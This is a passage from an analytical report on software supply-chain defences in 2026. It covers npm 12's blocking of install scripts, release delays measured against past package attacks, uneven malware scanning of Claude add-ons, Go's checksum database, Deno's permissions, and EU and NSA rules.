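GitHub introduced the new restrictions as warnings in npm 11.16, so that developers could see what would break before GitHub turned the restrictions on in version 12. The most awkward failures are delayed, because the installation still succeeds when npm skips a script. ApostropheCMS, which makes website software, warned its users that image processing, a database driver or a build tool could then fail when the program runs or goes live. Someone who ignored npm's warning may not connect it with the failure.

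The change could also confuse cautious people who had already turned off all scripts. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, writes that the old setting for doing this can interfere with the new approval list. npm may report that nothing is waiting for approval and ignore the approvals a team has recorded. Neither ApostropheCMS nor Trent counts how many projects had the problems they describe.

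The benefit depends on how many people use npm 12. Most developers get npm with Node, so npm's team asked Node's maintainers to include the new version in the next major release and in Node 24 and 26, which were already in wide use. An agent working on a machine without npm 12 still gets the old default.

Attackers used several methods in the months after npm 12's release. The malware in AsyncAPI's packages, published six days after the release, ran when a program loaded an infected package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. The August worm still relied on install scripts. In September's MemTensor attack, the npm malware ran when the agent program OpenClaw started up and used its memory plug-in, and the PyPI malware ran when a program loaded the library.

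There is little evidence that npm 12 pushed attackers away from install scripts. Microsoft thought AsyncAPI's attackers left out install scripts to evade scanners that look for them, which was already a good reason to do so before July. The event-stream attacker had also waited for a step after installation in 2018. A better test would be to track the share of new npm malware that uses install scripts each month and compare it with the 93.9% that Zahan and colleagues found in 2021. Even then, better scanning of ordinary code could lower the share without any change in attackers' methods.

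pnpm and Bun offer something closer to a comparison group. When Shai-Hulud struck in September 2025, people using pnpm 10 already had dependencies' scripts blocked, while npm users downloading the same packages did not. Infection rates among the two groups would give a reasonable estimate of what the default is worth, with some allowance for pnpm users being more careful. But Microsoft's reports on the 2026 attacks don't break down the victims by installer, and without such figures the comparison can't be made.

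pnpm's experience is more informative about the cost. It had a large user base to upset in January 2025, and fifteen months later its developers added another strict default. They evidently didn't regret the first one enough to change course. Microsoft also had experience of its own to draw on. Robert reports that NuGet, its registry for .NET code, dropped install-time code in 2017 when it adopted a new project format. That was three years before Microsoft's GitHub bought npm.

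### Waiting before installing

A release delay makes the installer ignore any version that is less than, say, a day old. If someone discovers malware within that day and the registry removes it, people who waited never receive it. pnpm has imposed a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but it is off by default, and Python's pip has one too. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, began waiting three days by default on July 14, 2026. This delay doesn't help when an agent runs `npm install` itself, because the command bypasses Dependabot.

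The timing of past attacks gives a rough idea of how much a delay could prevent. The table covers eight package attacks whose timing is fairly well known.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would 24 hours have been enough? | Would seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, 2018 | Under 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| event-stream, 2018 | 78 days | No | No |
| Nx, 2025 | Up to 12 hours | Yes | Yes |
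| postmark-mcp, 2025 | About a week | No | Uncertain |
| TanStack, 2026 | Hours | Yes | Yes |
| AsyncAPI, 2026 | Same day | Probably | Yes |
| keyv, 2026 | Under 2 hours as the default version | Yes | Yes |
| MemTensor, 2026 | At most 5 days | Uncertain | Yes |

A one-day delay would have protected people from about five of the eight attacks, and a seven-day delay from six or seven. The security engineer William Woodruff made a similar count in 2025 and found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week. Both lists leave out undetected attacks, so the true share may be lower.

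Security companies scan new packages without using them in real projects, so they can find malware even if everyone else waits a week to install new releases. This addresses the usual objection that somebody has to go first. If nobody examined releases during that week, the malware would just arrive a week later. Outside researchers or companies found at least four of the eight attacks in the table, while ordinary users reported eslint-scope and event-stream. Many people also don't wait. Microsoft saw someone's computer download the main malicious AsyncAPI release 19 minutes after it appeared.

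If the attack is a worm, a delay can also protect people who don't use it. Suppose each infected maintainer passes the worm to three others before the registry steps in. After four rounds, one infection has led to 120 more. If 80% of maintainers wait long enough to miss the bad release, each infection leads to only 0.6 more on average, and the outbreak dies out after about 1.5 further infections. Real worms don't spread this evenly, but the example shows why a default delay matters more than an option that only careful people turn on.

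Attackers can adapt by making malware that does nothing suspicious at first. The program that AsyncAPI's attackers installed could steal passwords and spread itself, but those functions were switched off in the version Microsoft studied, which could receive instructions later. A seven-day delay will not stop malware that does nothing suspicious for eight days unless somebody recognizes the code by reading it.

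The clearest drawback of a delay is that it holds back fixes as well as attacks. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates, and npm now warns users when its delay blocks a fix and lets them exempt chosen packages. Robert points out that an exempt package loses the protection where it may matter most. An exemption for security updates is safer if it depends on a published advisory rather than the package author's word, since an attacker can call any release an urgent fix.

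### Who gets a malware check

A marketplace owner can check tools once for every user before anyone installs them, but owners don't always offer the check to everyone. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude skills and plugins to companies on its Team plan in February. In August it began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats.

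Anthropic advises other customers to use skills only from trusted sources and to audit anything else thoroughly. A ten-person company may have nobody who can do that audit. On the Team plan, an administrator can see the names of skills that employees create but not the files inside them, and no audit logs record which skill ran. An owner can turn off skill creation for the whole company, which is safe but gives up much of what the company is paying for.

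Microsoft, by contrast, scans every extension in Visual Studio Code's store for malware, whatever the user pays. The difference fits Anderson's theory of misplaced costs quite well. A bad skill mostly harms the company that installs it, but a large customer can demand protection before it buys. Anthropic may also have limited a new and imperfect scanner to customers with staff to handle its false alarms. The available account comes from a critic and doesn't give Anthropic's reasons.

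It's hard to estimate what smaller customers lose by not having the scan. Anthropic tells Enterprise customers that the scan isn't a guarantee, and in the benchmarks, other skill scanners differed widely in how many attacks they missed and how many false alarms they raised. A fair test would compare the malicious skills that reach each group. Enterprise customers probably differ from smaller ones in too many other ways for incident rates alone to show the scan's effect.

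Free scanning for everyone can also fail. In September 2026, Woollacott reported, a worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning after a gap of 111 days. The month before, according to Aleinikov, GitHub had added a public list of known malicious packages to its advisory database. npm's audit command checks a project against that database, so it can warn people about malware that someone has already reported, but not about a package that nobody has examined yet.

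In autumn 2026 GitHub also began a public preview of a package firewall. Rojas describes it as a checkpoint between the registry and the machines or coding agents that download from it. It could be useful for agents because it doesn't rely on the agent noticing a warning or the user reading one. The preview has produced no results yet.

### Go and Deno

Some package systems never had npm's problem. Composer, the package manager for PHP, doesn't run scripts from dependencies. Neither does the programming language Go, which downloads packages as source code and compiles them without running any of that code. Robert warns that this doesn't prove their designers had more foresight, because these systems work differently and may not have needed install scripts.

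Go's best-known protection, the checksum database, came ten years after the language. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the string. When someone first requests a new version of a public package, the database records its checksum. When others download that version, their copies of Go check it against the record. The database is an append-only log, which makes it hard for its operator to alter an old entry or show different people different answers without being caught.

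Google turned Go's checksum database on by default in 2019, when Go already had many users. Most developers didn't have to do anything, because the check succeeds silently if nobody has changed the package. Companies with private code had to change a setting to keep their package names from reaching Google. Go is therefore a better example of a protection added late with little disruption than of one built in from the start.

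PyPI came closer to Go's approach in July 2026, when it began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with stolen credentials could add a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. PyPI estimated in advance how disruptive the rule would be. Trent reports that only 56 of its 15,000 most downloaded packages, about 0.4%, had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old, though this counts only one reason for a late upload.

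Making a published version permanent also preserves any malicious code in it. In 2025 the security company Socket reported that Go's public mirror, which stores copies of packages, had kept serving a backdoored imitation of a database package for more than three years. The attacker had since replaced the code on GitHub with a clean version, so anyone who read it there saw nothing wrong. The checksum database prevents a version from being swapped for different code, but it doesn't check whether the original was safe.

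Deno comes closer to having had protections from the start. Its creator, Ryan Dahl, also created Node, and in a 2018 talk called *10 Things I Regret About Node.js*, he said he should have thought more about security. Node's JavaScript engine was already a good sandbox, but Node gave every program access to the whole computer and network. He thought a tool that checks code for style errors didn't need that access. He also regretted tying Node to npm's package format.

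A program running in Deno can't read files or use the network unless the user allows it. The limits apply to the whole program, so a date package inside an invoice program gets every permission the invoice program has. A program allowed to start other programs can escape the limits, and a user can grant every permission with a single option.

Deno has remained much smaller than Node, but it's hard to tell how much safety slowed its adoption. When version 1.0 came out in 2020, Deno couldn't run most existing npm packages, so Dahl had given up the benefits of Node's installed base at the same time as he added permissions. Its developers later added support for npm packages and made compatibility with Node a main feature of version 2 in 2024, apparently because they saw incompatibility as a serious obstacle.

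Bun helps separate the two explanations. It launched without Deno's permission system and emphasized speed and compatibility with npm, yet it also stayed well behind Node in its first years. So a newcomer can remain small even without a permission system, as Arthur's model would predict. Permissions may still have put some people off Deno, but measuring that effect would require two versions of Deno that differed only in their defaults.

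### Laws and government advice

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the largest attempt so far to make software companies responsible for the security of what they sell. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities for a stated period, normally at least five years. They will also have to take care when using other people's components, including free ones. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

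The EU's Cyber Resilience Act was adopted in 2024. From September 11, 2026, it requires manufacturers to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027.

Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose fall outside the Act. It sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards, which are organizations that support free software intended for commercial use. The foundations behind Python and MCP probably qualify as stewards. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting requirements, but the Act exempts them from fines. A company that sells an agent in Europe has the full duties, even if the agent relies on a connector standard maintained by a steward.

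This division makes sense if the seller has the money and the steward doesn't. But it may leave a gap, because a seller can inspect a connector before shipping it, while only MCP's maintainers can change the standard, and the Act gives them little direct reason to do so. Sellers could pay for the work or press the maintainers to do it, as Anderson's theory would predict once sellers bear the losses.

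It is too early to measure any of this. npm 12 appeared two months before the reporting duties began and seventeen months before most of the law's other duties, so the law could have influenced GitHub. But Shai-Hulud had happened ten months before npm 12, and pnpm had made the same change before Shai-Hulud. Because software companies usually release one version worldwide, there may never be a good comparison group outside Europe. The reporting duties might improve the records, although the reports go to authorities and many may stay confidential.

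The NSA's guidance on MCP, published in May 2026, is advisory. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, relays a comparison of that guidance with a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that studies software security. Two of the ten risks concern the text an agent reads, and the other eight, including credentials and excessive permissions, concern the systems around the agent. Dhamsania recommends that companies put a gateway in front of all their MCP servers to check identities, limit permissions and keep logs, and finds the same approach in guidance from the NSA and Microsoft.

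A gateway lets a company correct weak servers without waiting for every author to update them. This is useful because, as Dhamsania notes, a server from MCP's first year may still follow rules that the standard has dropped. But if the gateway fails, it could expose everything behind it. MCP's maintainers tightened login again in July, two months after the NSA's guidance came out. They had already done so three times before the guidance, so it may not have prompted the July change. It is still unclear how many companies have followed the NSA's advice.

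### Reviews triggered by use

Another proposal is to require a security review when a tool reaches a set level of use. This would spare hobbyists, whose projects mostly stay small, while making it harder for a successful tool's early defaults to stay in place because nobody reconsidered them. The EU already does something like this for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have to assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits. npm's two-factor authentication rule for popular packages is a modest version of the same idea.

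An example with invented numbers, close to those used earlier for rational deferral, shows the appeal of reviewing tools when they reach moderate use. Suppose 20 tools out of 1,000 will become important. Protecting all 1,000 at launch takes 1,000 units of work. Waiting until the 20 are important takes 20 units of work per tool, and users suffer 80 units of harm per tool before the repair, for a total of 2,000. Suppose instead that 40 tools are repaired when they reach moderate use. If each repair takes 5 units of work and users suffer only 10 units of harm for each of the 20 important tools, the total is 400.

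The result depends on having enough time between moderate and heavy use, which npm had and skills did not. If a tool grows so fast that the review prevents none of the harm, the total in the example rises to 1,800, which is more than the total for protecting everything at launch. The right time to review a heavily promoted standard is therefore probably at launch.

Choosing what to count would also be difficult. Download figures are a poor measure of how widely a package is used, and an attacker can inflate them. A threshold could instead be based on reach, as Zimmermann and colleagues measured it. Neither measure would have caught postmark-mcp, which had too few users. A trigger is better suited to shared defaults and standards than to individual malicious packages.

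A review may also change nothing. npm examined Saccone's report in 2016, understood it and kept its default. A useful rule would need to specify who can require a change, or at least make the owner publish its reasons and a date for the next review. Volunteers would need money for the work, since many already have too little time for security. Without it, some might try to stay below the threshold, much as the maintainer of atomicwrites tried to remove the package's critical label.
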